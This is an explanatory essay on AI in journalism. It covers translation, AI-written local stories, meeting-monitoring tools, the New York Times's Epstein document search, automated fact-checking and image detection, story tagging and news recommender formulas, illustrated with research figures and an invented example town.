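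The errors that matter most in news are often small. In German, "Der Verdächtige soll geflohen sein" means that the suspect has reportedly fled. Any editor would notice the mistranslation "the suspect should have fled" because it makes no sense. But "the suspect has fled" reads naturally and turns an allegation into a fact, and only someone who checks the German will catch the error.

Some publishers use AI to translate news faster and into more languages. Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, began with AI translation from English into Korean and has added Japanese, German, French and Arabic. Its executive Ingrid Verschuren said in Digiday's *How publishers from Dow Jones and Business Insider to People Inc. are approaching AI in 2026* that the delay between the English and translated versions is much shorter than with human translators. Among smaller outlets, Zamaneh Media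 cut the time to publish a translated article in English from days to less than an hour, according to the Online News Association's *Transforming Workflows with AI at Zamaneh Media*. Legit.ng in Nigeria halved its translation times and expanded its coverage in Hausa, according to All About Newspapers' *WAN-IFRA's 6th AI report reveals publishers' perspective on value equation*.

These are the outlets' own accounts. "Days" may include the time an article spent waiting for a translator, so the accounts show that readers get translations sooner, but not how many hours of work the newsroom saves.

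### An experiment with automated reports

Most of the examples so far begin with one clean source. In *How can AI agents support journalists' work?*, Maltezos, Kyrychenko and Knuutila (2025) of the University of Helsinki tried the harder task of automatically producing a daily report from thousands of unverified posts. They first interviewed twelve journalists from Finnish and international media, most of whom covered the war in Ukraine. The journalists relied on the messaging service Telegram because news appeared there sooner than on the wires, but they could not keep up with the volume, and many did not read Russian or Ukrainian. They wanted software that would filter, translate and summarise posts and link to the originals so they could check them.

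The researchers built TeleFlash, a system that collected the previous 24 hours of posts from more than 170 Telegram channels at six every morning. It kept the posts that matched a list of search patterns, such as the words for "Finland" and "Finnish" in English, Russian and Ukrainian. Journalists could change the list without programming. One of OpenAI's GPT models then summarised the remaining posts. It was instructed to stick to facts, avoid speculation and cite the number of each post it used, and the system turned these numbers into links. Journalists received one report in English and one in Finnish through the workplace chat program Slack, along with figures on how widely the posts had spread.

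Of more than thirty journalists invited to test TeleFlash, eleven joined, some only after days or weeks. Several were unfamiliar with Slack. The researchers could see that people were opening the reports, but they received no comments through the feedback channel or a separate questionnaire.

The evaluation therefore comes mainly from the researchers, who compared their system with eleven needs from the interviews. They judged that it met four, including filtering and summarising, partly met another four, including handling several languages, and did not meet three: covering platforms other than Telegram, training users and telling credible sources from unreliable ones. One journalist had called this last problem the biggest challenge. TeleFlash can accurately summarise a false rumour and link the journalist to it.

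The pilot also turned up a factual error: two posts mentioned the same person, but the report implied that they were about different people. Checking the claims one by one may miss such a mistake, because each can match its source. The researchers also found it hard to judge the system's choice of posts. They had told the model to decide which posts were newsworthy, but how well it did this could vary, and nobody could follow its reasoning.

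The experiment had eleven testers, received no written feedback and didn't measure time or error rates, so it can't show whether such reports help a newsroom. Its most useful result may be that most of those invited never tried it, even though the journalists had asked for almost exactly this tool.

### Reporters who gather, software that writes

Cleveland's *Plain Dealer* has gone further than most mainstream newspapers by separating reporting from writing for some of its stories. Its newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71. In January 2026 its editor, Chris Quinn, hired Joshua Newman to run an AI "rewrite desk", named after the journalists who used to take calls from reporters in the field and turn their notes into prose.

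The desk mostly handles short, simple stories from three suburban counties. *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human* (Oremus and Nover, 2026) describes the process. A reporter sends notes and quotations to the rewrite editor, who has an AI tool turn them into a full draft. The editor reviews the draft, and the reporter then reads it before publication. The newspaper expects reporters in these counties to file four stories a day. Some are rewritten press releases, but others need more reporting, such as a 600-word article on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers.

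Quinn's main reason is time. In a column on 14 February he wrote that taking writing out of reporters' work had freed an extra workday a week for each of them. They are supposed to spend it on what AI can't do, like having coffee with a mayor or police chief. He also pointed to coverage, because the desk restores some of the local news the paper lost when it closed most of its outlying offices, and to money. Poynter quoted him as writing, about the paper's later AI-made videos, that it lacked the resources "to do it any other way".

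The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) adds that the paper created its rewrite desk partly because its earlier AI tools had produced more stories than expected, and reporters ended up typing more than ever. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, told CJR that reporters file as many stories a week as before and have gained a day for reporting. She said the AI does make things up and most often gets quotations wrong, but that none of these errors had been published. One staff member told Oremus and Nover that the AI stories get far less checking than the paper claims, which Quinn disputes.

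Quinn's column also criticised journalism schools, because a graduate had withdrawn from a job that involved no writing. Kennedy (2026), in *An AI-boosting editor blasts j-schools as being out of touch*, replied that the reality was more complex. Many journalists objected more sharply. Convulsions' *AI Didn't Write This*, by a reporter who started in 1985, described AI as robbing reporters of at least half the job.

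The strongest objection to having AI write stories is that writing is part of thinking a story through. A reporter who has to write "the council had known about the weak wall since" discovers that the date is missing and rings the council again. If the reporter sends in notes instead, a model can produce a smooth paragraph without the date, and nobody notices the gap. Nick Diakopoulos of Northwestern University has made the related point that AI tools struggle to judge how credible a source is, what matters to a community and what a story's main point should be. Readers might therefore learn what happened but not why it matters.

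This objection has less force for short items. CJR's *How Journalists Can Make AI Work for Them* argues that students must learn to draft their own stories because writing and thinking are intertwined. It accepts AI drafts of sports results and company earnings, but not of features, analysis or investigations. The *Plain Dealer* draws a similar line, and people still write most of its longer stories. Hannah Drown, a reporter who uses the desk, said that she still outlines each story and decides what the news is. A reporter who does that has done much of the thinking before the model starts, while one who forwards a transcript has done very little. The old rewriters also worked from other people's notes, but they could ask the reporter on the phone about anything missing. Newman can also ask, but he may not have time with four stories a day coming from each reporter.

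### Time saved and time spent checking

AI drafting saves time only if instructing the model, checking its draft and correcting it takes less time than writing without AI. Suppose a journalist could write the Aldbrook brief in 20 minutes. Instructing the model takes 2 minutes, checking twelve claims at a minute each takes 12, and correcting seven of them takes another 7. The total is 21 minutes, one minute longer than writing it without AI. If links to the source halve the checking time, the journalist saves 5 minutes. Skipping the checks and corrections saves 18, which is a strong temptation near a deadline.

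Most published figures are estimates by people who introduced the system. The estimate of an extra day a week in Cleveland comes from Quinn and Atassi, and the figure of 20 per cent for the earnings stories came from the AP. For the largest independent study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in late 2024, covering eleven occupations, including journalism. Waugh (2025), in *Study finds journalists are on AI frontline and yet to be replaced*, reported the results for journalists from an earlier version. Sixty-seven per cent said that chatbots saved them time, but their savings were at the lower end of the eleven occupations and came to only a few minutes a day. These figures are also the workers' own estimates, and they cover all uses of chatbots with the models available in 2024.

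Some of the time saved goes into new work that AI creates. Across the eleven occupations, 35 per cent of these new tasks were reviewing AI output or checking that the use of AI met ethical and other rules. For journalists, this meant fact-checking and editing AI text. Among chatbot users, 85 per cent spent the time they saved on other tasks.

A Reuters Institute report found that journalists in Britain who used AI more often were more likely to feel they spent too much time on low-level work, and were no happier with the time they had for complex and creative tasks. Neil Thurman, who co-wrote the report, told Press Gazette that AI "hasn't dramatically lightened journalists' grunt work". But journalists with a lot of routine work may simply have more reason to use AI.

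The Norwegian election quizzes show how much depends on who checks the AI's output. NRK expanded its quiz because it expected AI to speed up the work. Its quiz maker, the most experienced in the study, found serious errors and gave up on the tool because correcting it took longer than doing the job himself, which left him with what he called "an insane amount of work". TV2 spent less time on its quiz than in earlier years. Its intern checked whatever looked wrong to her but not always the rest, and four or five errors got into the quiz. She told Reisjå and Løvlie that she would have preferred to do the work by hand if she'd had time.

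## How does AI search sources and check claims?

Reporters have to find out that something has happened and confirm it before anyone can write about it. AI tools can search more recordings and documents than any newsroom could, but a person still has to check each lead they produce.

### Transcripts and public meetings

Transcription software picks the words that most probably match the sounds in a recording. Its mistakes are usually real words that fit the sentence, so a spell-checker won't find them. RJI's *New tool combines AI, human judgment to create video highlights* quotes a local editor, Ownbey, on a council meeting about a housing subdivision. The council had discussed "replatting", which means redrawing the boundaries of plots of land, but the transcript had "replanting". Ownbey, who also watches the council's meetings, caught the error, but someone who had only the transcript might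 have missed it.

A dropped "not" or a sentence under the wrong speaker's name can do more damage, so reporters should listen again to any passage they want to quote. Transcripts still save a lot of time. CT Mirror, a Connecticut newsroom, built Legitalk, which transcribes the state legislature's hearings and indexes them by speaker and bill number. According to the newsletter News Machines (2026), a housing reporter needed two hours to read the transcript of an eight-hour committee meeting.

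Other tools pick out possible stories. When a town uploads a meeting to YouTube, the Public Meeting Monitor at the broadcaster Connecticut Public transcribes it, applies the newsroom's instructions and posts up to three potentially newsworthy items to an internal channel. One item came from a seemingly routine finance board discussion that mentioned unusual spending decisions. Investigative editor Jim Haddadin said that two of the broadcaster's highest-engagement stories of the year began with tips from the tool. The Local Media Association, which had given the tool an award, reported these details in *How Connecticut Public Used AI to Uncover More Local Stories* (2026).

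MPR News in Minnesota uses a similar tool, LocalLens, to follow 250 local governments. In one LocalLens report, an editor noticed that a school district was considering whether to stop paying for employees' Ozempic and similar drugs. No reporter had attended the meeting. A reporter followed up on the tip, found a second district considering the same change, and wrote about the trend. This account comes from Pierce's *Building audience trust*, a sponsored article about a tool that belongs to MPR's sister organisation.

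The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s monitoring tool also searches transcripts for keywords, according to the newspaper's Online Journalism Awards entry. Keywords work for subjects that a newsroom already follows, but few editors would think of listing "Ozempic" for school board meetings. A language model can pick up a subject that nobody listed, but if it is limited to reporting three items, editors won't know about a fourth. The accounts from Connecticut and Minnesota describe stories that the tools found, but give no figures for missed stories or useless tips.

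For each tip, the reporter has to watch the relevant part of the recording, get the meeting papers and ring the people involved. A deal that councillors made before the meeting won't be in any recording.

### Three million pages on Jeffrey Epstein

On 30 January 2026 the US Department of Justice released about three million pages on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. Two weeks later, about 24 *New York Times* journalists had reviewed roughly 3 per cent of the pages, according to The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*. At that pace, reviewing the rest would have taken them more than a year.

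A keyword search finds only the words a reporter thinks to type. Semantic search turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, so a search for "payment" can find "the wire went through". The *Times* had both, but its investigations editor Kirsten Danis told the Reuters Institute that the real challenge was "finding the unknowns".

The newspaper therefore built an AI agent, the Epstein Files Engine (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026). A reporter typed a question in plain English, such as what unreported information the files contained about a certain person. A language model turned the question into separate searches of the released files, the *Times* archive and a feed of other outlets' headlines. It then wrote a report that cited the documents and listed existing coverage.

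Much of the release repeated older material, so the system also had to recognise duplicate pages. It compared each page with others and gave each pair a score:

s = (t + v + 1) / 3

Here t measures how similar the two texts are, and v measures how similar the pages look. Each is 1 for a perfect match. The system treated pairs scoring 0.92 or more as duplicates, so two pages with identical text counted as duplicates if v was at least 0.76.

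Nguyen and colleagues later checked 400 pairs by hand and estimated that the rule caught 86 per cent of real duplicates, but that only 28 per cent of the pages it flagged were duplicates. It flagged about 630,000 pages, so some 450,000 flags were probably wrong. They accepted these errors to clear away repeats during a breaking story. But the example search they published leaves out flagged pages, and some of these were second copies with different passages blacked out, which can reveal a name that the first copy hides.

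The *Times* told its reporters to treat the Engine's reports as fallible, not to trust its statistics, and to check every finding against the cited documents and add their own reporting. By mid-June more than 100 journalists had asked it 4,500 questions. About 60 of the resulting reports covered particular subjects in detail, and at least 20 contributed to published articles, including stories on the departure of Goldman Sachs's top lawyer and on Epstein's childhood. Most leads failed when checked, and many of the questions that led to no story concerned living people and unproven allegations.

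If a cited email mentions a meeting, reporters still need flight logs or other records to confirm it took place. George Zornick of the *Guardian* also told the Reuters Institute that AI can overstate a person's connection to Epstein, which is a serious legal risk.

The Engine's builders compiled this record and ran no comparison with reporters who lacked it, so it's unclear how many of the 20 stories the *Times* would have found anyway. People searching by hand also made discoveries. The BBC's report that Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former prince, appeared to have shared confidential documents with Epstein began with a radio listener who had searched the files for initials, shortened names and places.

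Document search is also the main use of AI that Pulitzer Prize entrants disclose. The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI use* counts eight winners and finalists that disclosed using AI in 2026. The AP used it to search tens of thousands of leaked documents on Chinese surveillance technology. The *Minnesota Star Tribune* used ChatGPT to translate an attacker's diary written in imitation Cyrillic, then asked language experts to check the translation.

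An AI-generated count is harder to check than a lead, because a reporter can open the document behind a lead but not the hundreds of thousands of files behind a percentage. The Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism* describes how reporters ran two image-recognition models over 525,000 images from the chatbot Grok and concluded that at least 41 per cent of its posts likely contained sexualised images of women. Such a figure depends on the models' error rates, which a newsroom can estimate by having people label a random sample. The *Guardian* spent more than a year building and tuning a model for its study of a century of anti-immigration language in the British Parliament, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026*.

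### One claim in four steps

Automated fact-checking has four main steps: finding a claim worth checking, matching it to earlier fact-checks, retrieving evidence and proposing a verdict. Suppose a candidate in Aldbrook, the invented town with the damaged flood wall, says in a debate, "This council is a disgrace, and the region is paying for the entire flood wall."

| Step | What the software should do | What can go wrong |
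|---|---|---|
| Find the claim | Ignore the insult and pick out the statement about the region | It flags the insult too |
| Match it to earlier checks | Find any fact-check of the same claim in other words | It offers a check on another town's wall |
| Retrieve evidence | Find the press release, which gives "up to 60 per cent" | It finds only a headline, "Region to pay for flood wall" |
| Propose a verdict | Mark the claim as refuted | It marks the claim as supported because the headline seems to agree |

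Fact-checkers already use AI for the first step of their work, finding claims to check. The Reuters Institute reports that Full Fact in Britain and Maldita in Spain have developed systems that detect and classify claims across millions of sentences. A newer version ranks claims by the harm they might cause. Test scores can overstate how well such software will work in practice. *MultiCW* (2026), a test collection, has a balanced mix of sentences that are and aren't worth checking, but most sentences in a real debate aren't worth checking, so a larger share of the software's flags will be wrong there than in the test.

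Matching new claims to old fact-checks relies on the same kind of search by meaning that was used on the Epstein files. It struggles with details, because "the region pays 60 per cent" and "the region pays 100 per cent" are very similar sentences. Wrong matches do fairly little harm as long as a person reads the old fact-check before reusing it. If the search misses a match, a fact-checker has to repeat the work.

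How well AI fact-checking systems find relevant evidence varies widely between collections of claims. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested leading systems on four such collections. On expert-written scientific claims, with about 5,000 abstracts to search, the best system's first five results contained 73 per cent of the relevant abstracts. On social media posts about climate, with 394,000 abstracts to search, the best figure was 12 per cent. When the researchers replaced the retrieved evidence with the correct evidence, verdicts became 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate.

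Poor evidence can make fact-checking less accurate than no evidence. On the climate posts, language models became less accurate when they received the search results. The most accurate program there, at 62 per cent, saw only the claims. It had probably learned which wordings tended to go with each verdict in that collection, and that wouldn't help in Aldbrook.

Researchers usually test AI verdicts on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. The possible verdicts are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o was 53.2 per cent accurate without any evidence, while a system that combined it with a store of web articles was 72.4 per cent accurate. HerO, which is built on Meta's Llama 3.1, reached 75.2 per cent. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

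The 2025 AVeriTeC competition was stricter because a verdict counted only if the system had also found good enough evidence (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). The winner scored 0.33 (*AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, 2025), so it gave the right verdict with good enough evidence for about one claim in three. Entrants could use only freely downloadable models and had a minute per claim, which lowered the scores.

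A model can also have the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model on 293 claims. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence showing that the holiday honours those contributions. The model wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A program that checks verdicts then found no passage to support this and changed it to "not enough information".

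When the evidence was easy to find, the search returned all of it for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle. The model had all the evidence for 33 of these. It gave that answer itself for 15, and the checking program overruled its verdict for the other 18. When the same system had to search full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model run extra searches did not restore the lost accuracy.

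Usmanova and colleagues call retrieval the main bottleneck. They are probably right about news, where evidence is often hard to find and may not be online, but better searching would not have fixed the Labor Day error. Pavlíček and colleagues also cite the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, in which no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence, the ones a careful fact-checker most needs to recognise.

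### Detecting AI-made images and video

Fact-checkers also have to judge images. At Aos Fatos, a Brazilian fact-checking organisation, 16 per cent of the 619 checks in 2025 involved AI-made content, according to the Reuters Institute.

Developers train a detector on many real and AI-made images until it can tell them apart by small patterns in the pixels. Detectors for video can also compare successive frames or check whether lip movements match the sound. The detector gives each image or video a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. Images from a new generator may lack the patterns it learned, and a screenshot or a messaging app's compression can erase them. Some companies instead add an invisible watermark to the images their AI produces. A watermark is strong evidence that an image is AI-made, but a missing one is only weak evidence that an image is real, because many generators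 don't add them.

A detector's accuracy can also mislead when fakes are rare. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 images, 20 of them fake, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real images. It would flag 18 fakes and 49 real images, so most of the flagged images would be real.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake images | 18 | 2 | 20 |
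| Real images | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are right, or 27 per cent. An editor who rejected every flagged image would throw out 49 genuine ones to stop 18 fakes. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of fakes among the images, c the share of fakes that the detector catches and f the share of real images that it wrongly flags. If 16 per cent of the images were fake, the same detector would be right in 77 per cent of its alarms. It therefore works better on images that already look suspicious than on everything that arrives.

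If a second detector with the same error rates checked the 67 flagged images, about 19 would still be flagged, 16 of them fake. This assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently, but detectors trained on similar images are likely to make the same mistakes.

A detector's alarm is a reason to look further. The fact-checker can search for the earliest copy, ask who took the picture and compare buildings and weather with other pictures of the place. These checks also catch a real photograph of an older flood with a false caption, which no detector can do. To check screenshots of supposed Epstein emails, Zornick's team at the *Guardian* looks for the original document in the archive.

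### Should a model give the verdict?

Many newsrooms use AI only to find material. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an agent is most useful for searching sources and a newspaper's own archive, while journalists make the judgements. Some researchers and fact-checkers are developing tools that do more than search. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), a yearly fact-checking competition, added a task in which software drafts the whole fact-checking article. Aos Fatos is developing a tool, Busca Fatos, to check live coverage.

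The case for machine verdicts rests on speed and volume. Nobody can check millions of sentences by hand, and a correction published three days after a debate reaches few of the people who heard the false claim. Readers given only a list of sources also have to judge the claim themselves.

A one-word verdict hides how the software reached it and depends on rules that readers can't see. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news answers, raters mark a claim as true unless evidence clearly contradicts it, even if the evidence is ambiguous. Under Pavlíček and colleagues' rules, a claim with ambiguous evidence would more likely be marked "not enough information". Either rule can suit a test, but a newspaper that printed "true" for such a claim would mislead its readers.

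A proposed verdict is easier to justify inside the newsroom, where a fact-checker sees it next to the evidence and a mistake may waste only a few minutes. It can still do harm if the newsroom uses it to decide which claims a person looks at. If the software marked the Aldbrook candidate's claim as supported, the claim would drop to the bottom of the list and nobody would open the press release.

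## How does AI tag stories and predict what readers want?

The *New York Times* publishes more than 250 stories a day but has room for only 50 to 60 on its home page, according to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024). Software now helps choose which stories appear there, using their tags and predictions of what readers will click on and pay for.

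### Tags from a standard list

Tags work best when everyone uses the same ones. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news organisations, therefore maintains Media Topics, a list of more than 1,000 subjects under 17 main headings such as sport, politics and weather. Software that works from the list can't assign a tag that isn't on it. IPTC adds terms when members ask for them, and it added "drowning", "women" and "men" at the request of agencies in Denmark, Norway and France.

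*Tagging tool at The New York Times*, an older account by Parrucci, the newspaper's senior taxonomist, lists how the newspaper uses its tags. They feed topic pages, alerts, site search, recommendations and the archive, and help it place advertising and syndicate stories to other publishers. A publisher can also attach labels for rights, for example to keep an agency photograph out of a package it resells.

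The *Times* used hand-written rules to suggest tags. If a story about John Adams contained "opera" or "Nixon in China", the software suggested the composer, and if it contained "federalist", the American president. An editor then picked from the suggestions. Rules work for a subject that has just appeared in the news, but people have to write and update them.

A classifier learns from stories that are already tagged. It gives each possible tag a score and assigns those that score high enough. Preparing the examples used to be the expensive part. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort articles in Slovenian, Croatian, Greek and Catalan under 17 main headings. Labelling 29,000 texts cost about €230 and took six hours. A smaller, cheaper model trained on 15,000 of them did as well as GPT-4o.

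### Wrong tags and missing tags

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 stories and tags those about the region around Aldbrook, the invented town with the damaged flood wall. Of the 1,000 stories, 100 concern the region. The classifier tags 120 stories, 90 of them correctly.

| | Tagged | Not tagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the region | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not about the region | 30 | 870 | 900 |
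| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of assigned tags that are right, and recall is the share of relevant stories that the software found. The F1 score combines them:

precision = 90 / 120 = 75 per cent

recall = 90 / 100 = 90 per cent

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.82

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. Software that tagged all 1,000 stories would have perfect recall but a precision of 10 per cent, giving an F1 of 0.18. Accuracy is less informative here, because the classifier is right about 960 of the 1,000 stories, but a program that never used the tag would be right about 900.

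The 30 wrong tags mostly annoy readers, who get alerts about places they don't follow and may turn the alerts off. A wrong tag for a person can do more damage, for example if a story about somebody appears on the topic page of a defendant with the same name. The 10 missing tags harm people without their knowledge. Residents who follow the region don't see the story about their flood wall, and a reporter who searches the archive years later concludes that the paper never covered it.

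A stricter threshold produces fewer wrong tags and more missing ones. A phone alert needs a strict threshold, while an archive search can use a loose one because the person searching can skip a bad result.

Human review is also better at catching wrong tags than missing ones. At dmg media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, an AI tool suggests tags and search headlines that journalists must approve (Henriksson, 2026, *How dmg media is building an AI 'foundational layer' for the newsroom*). A journalist can easily delete a bad suggestion but has to think of a tag that the tool left out. The *Times* therefore had its taxonomists reread a selection of each day's stories for both missing and unnecessary tags.

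In Kuzman and Ljubešić's test, GPT-4o averaged an F1 of 0.73 and the smaller model averaged 0.75. The smaller model scored 0.94 on weather but only about 0.6 on economy, lifestyle and human interest. People find these headings hard too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two human taggers scored 0.73 with each other, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.75 with them. Many of the errors are therefore judgement calls, such as whether a story about phone sales belongs under business or technology. GPT-4o was also more consistent than a person when labelling the same articles twice. That consistency is useful, but a model that misapplies "economy" will misfile the same kind of story every time.

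### Clicks, subscriptions and cancellations

To predict cancellations, a publisher trains a program on last year's subscriber records, which show who left and what each subscriber did beforehand, such as how often they visited and which sections they read. The program then estimates how likely each current subscriber is to leave, and the publisher can offer a discount to those most at risk. A similar program can estimate which visitors will subscribe or which readers will open a story.

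Clicks are the easiest of these to measure because they arrive within minutes, whereas a cancellation may come months later. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed 15 people who build recommenders at nine news organisations, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and Schibsted. One said the aim was to keep people on the platform, but the team could only measure and optimise fairly short-term results such as clicks and plays.

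Clicks also depend on where a story appears and how many likes it shows. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to pick one article from each of four lists of ten, shown in random order. In the version that showed likes and shares, 204 people made 816 choices. The top article got 17.8 per cent of the clicks and the bottom one 7.8 per cent. The researchers also assigned the numbers of likes at random, and articles with the highest number got 21 per cent of clicks, while those with the lowest got 7.2 per cent.

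Click counts therefore partly reflect where stories were placed, as well as how much they interested readers. A fairer test compares each story's share of clicks with the usual share for its position. By the figures in this experiment, a story with 10 per cent of the clicks at the bottom of the list would have done well, and one with 15 per cent at the top would have done badly. The participants were paid and had to choose something, so the effect may be larger or smaller on a real news site.

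### Headlines and comments

A headline test avoids the problem of placement by showing two versions of a headline in the same position to randomly chosen readers. If 5,000 people see each version and 100 click on one and 130 on the other, the difference is just large enough to be statistically significant. If only 500 people see each version and the clicks are 10 and 13, the click rates are the same as before, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Small local papers may therefore have too few readers to test most of their headlines.

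The test finds the headline that attracts more clicks, which may not be the more accurate one. "Region to pay for flood wall" could easily beat a version with "up to 60 per cent" in it. *Tracking the front page of the New York Times* (2021), an analyst's blog post, reported that the headlines the *Times* tested tended to get more dramatic over time. One person's analysis from five years ago is weak evidence for newspapers in general.

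Language models can also summarise reader comments by grouping similar ones and describing each group. This saves reading time when a story draws thousands of comments, but it favours points that many people make. If 200 readers call the Aldbrook council a disgrace and one points out that the flood damaged 800 metres of wall, not 600, the newsroom most needs to see that correction. People who comment are also a small and unusual part of the audience, so a summary of their views is a poor guide to what readers in general think.

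### Putting editorial values into a formula

The simplest recommender is a "most read" box, which ranks stories by clicks and needs no information about the reader. Its designers still have to choose how far back to count clicks. One engineer told Kareem and colleagues that if the box counts the past 24 hours, yesterday's most popular story still leads at four in the afternoon. Other recommenders suggest stories that people with similar habits have read (collaborative filtering) or stories similar to those the reader has already opened. Many systems combine these methods.

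In a 2025 preprint, Bastian and colleagues reviewed existing research on building journalistic approaches into algorithms. They conclude that a newsroom has to decide which features of stories and readers the software uses, how much weight each feature gets, and what result the software should aim for. Machine learning often sets the weights, but they suggest giving journalists some influence, such as the power to override the ranking when news breaks. They also found that individual journalists have little say in the design of these tools unless their employer sets up a way for them to give feedback. Most of the research consists of interviews and case studies in richer countries, so it gives more evidence of what newsrooms intend than of what readers end up seeing.

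The Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*, which belongs to Schibsted, has published its formula. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, describe how the software gives each story several scores from 0 to 100 and takes a weighted average:

score = (a × P + b × N + c × C + d × R) / (a + b + c + d)

P is the story's recent popularity. N combines how new the story is with a news value that a journalist sets on publication. C is how often readers who see the story on the front page click on it, and R is a prediction of how much it will interest this particular reader. Originally a was 0.5, b and c were each 0.25, and the formula had no R. *Aftenposten* tested a version that added R with a weight of 0.25, a fifth of the total.

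The table applies the formula to three invented stories and one reader who loves football. Each of the last two columns uses the original weights with one changed.

| Story | P | N | C | R | Original weights | d raised from 0 to 0.25 | b raised from 0.25 to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood wall contract | 40 | 90 | 40 | 30 | 52.5 | 48.0 | **65.0** |
| Singer's wedding | 90 | 40 | 80 | 20 | **75.0** | 64.0 | 63.3 |
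| Football club's new coach | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 60.0 | **68.0** | 60.0 |

The wedding leads with the original weights. Personalisation puts the coach first for this reader, and tripling the weight on N puts the flood wall first for everyone. Under the original weights, an editor couldn't put the flood wall first by raising its news value, because even an N of 100 would lift its score only to 55. Editors at *Aftenposten* place the first four stories by hand, along with three or four further down, and software fills up to 90 per cent of the remaining places.

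### The *Aftenposten* test

For 34 days from 30 November 2023, *Aftenposten* showed about half of 58,000 subscribers the original ranking on their phones and the other half the personalised one. The click-through rate, the share of displayed stories that readers opened, rose from 52.4 to 60.1 per cent, a relative increase of 14.6 per cent.

Most of that increase came from readers seeing fewer stories. Impressions per reader fell by 11.7 per cent, while clicks per reader rose by only 1.2 per cent. If clicks had not risen at all, the rate would still have reached almost 60 per cent. Holzleitner and colleagues think people found interesting stories with less scrolling, which is plausible. The researchers, some of whom work for Schibsted, use engagement as a proxy for keeping subscribers and did not measure cancellations.

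The same caution applies when publishers give figures without saying how many stories they showed. INMA's *Trusting the Machine* (2026), an award entry from the Norwegian publisher Amedia, reports that dividing top stories by reader group raised the click-through rate per teaser by 70 to 80 per cent.

### Diversity and house rules

Diversity is a property of the whole list, so weighting stories individually cannot make a page diverse. One solution is to rank the stories and then take points off any story whose subject already appears higher up. If a second football story scored 66 in the example above, a deduction of 10 would drop it below the wedding. *D-RDW* (2025) tests a stricter method, in which editors set the mix of articles they want and the software reorders the list to match.

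Editors first have to define diversity. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) separates variety from diversity that serves democracy, and lists five measures of the latter: how well a list of stories matches a reader's interests, how much different readers' lists overlap, the balance of viewpoints, how strongly the stories stir emotions, and the presence of minority voices. These aims can conflict, because matching each reader's interests more closely usually reduces the overlap between readers' lists.

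Most newsrooms in Kareem and colleagues' interviews also set fixed rules. Weather stories expire, and one organisation removes political titles from some recommendations to avoid promoting one side. Editors often discover they need a rule when something goes wrong. One recommender linked a report on arson attacks at a New York synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day because both concerned Jewish people, and editors objected.

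The *New York Times* lets editors pin a story to the top and guarantees less popular stories a minimum number of views before the algorithm takes over. Higher minimums can reduce overall engagement, so the newsroom and the data team negotiate them. One of the nine organisations that Kareem and colleagues studied gave up personalisation after six months, partly over fears of echo chambers, and now shows everyone the same page.

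### One story in many versions

Generative AI can also change a story for each audience. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, interviewed 16 media professionals, ten in Germany, four in China and two in Malaysia. The interviewees were mostly willing to let AI change a story's length, language or tone, but not its facts or stance. In practice, changes in wording are hard to separate from changes in meaning. A German radio producer pointed out that "they could open their shops again" hints at an earlier threat, while "they opened their shops again" does not.

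The interviewees worried that personalised news would leave the public with less shared knowledge, but they rarely raised similar worries about the AI tools they had set up for their own research. When a journalist in China researched a subject she had covered before, the AI returned only her own articles. Most interviewees treated such problems as faults to fix with a better prompt, although these problems also limit which sources get into a story.

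Yu and colleagues tested both concerns. In one case, they asked three AI systems to find figures from a publicly available German investigation. Two failed and the third gave wrong numbers, but all three answered correctly once they had the web address. The researchers also picked out two to four essential facts in each of 12 articles, then had language models rewrite the articles for five audiences. The main idea always survived, but the versions kept only about 75 per cent of the essential facts. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised that share by about 5 percentage points. When Google's Gemini rewrote the articles for language learners and for specialists, about a third of the essential facts it kept appeared in only one of the two versions.

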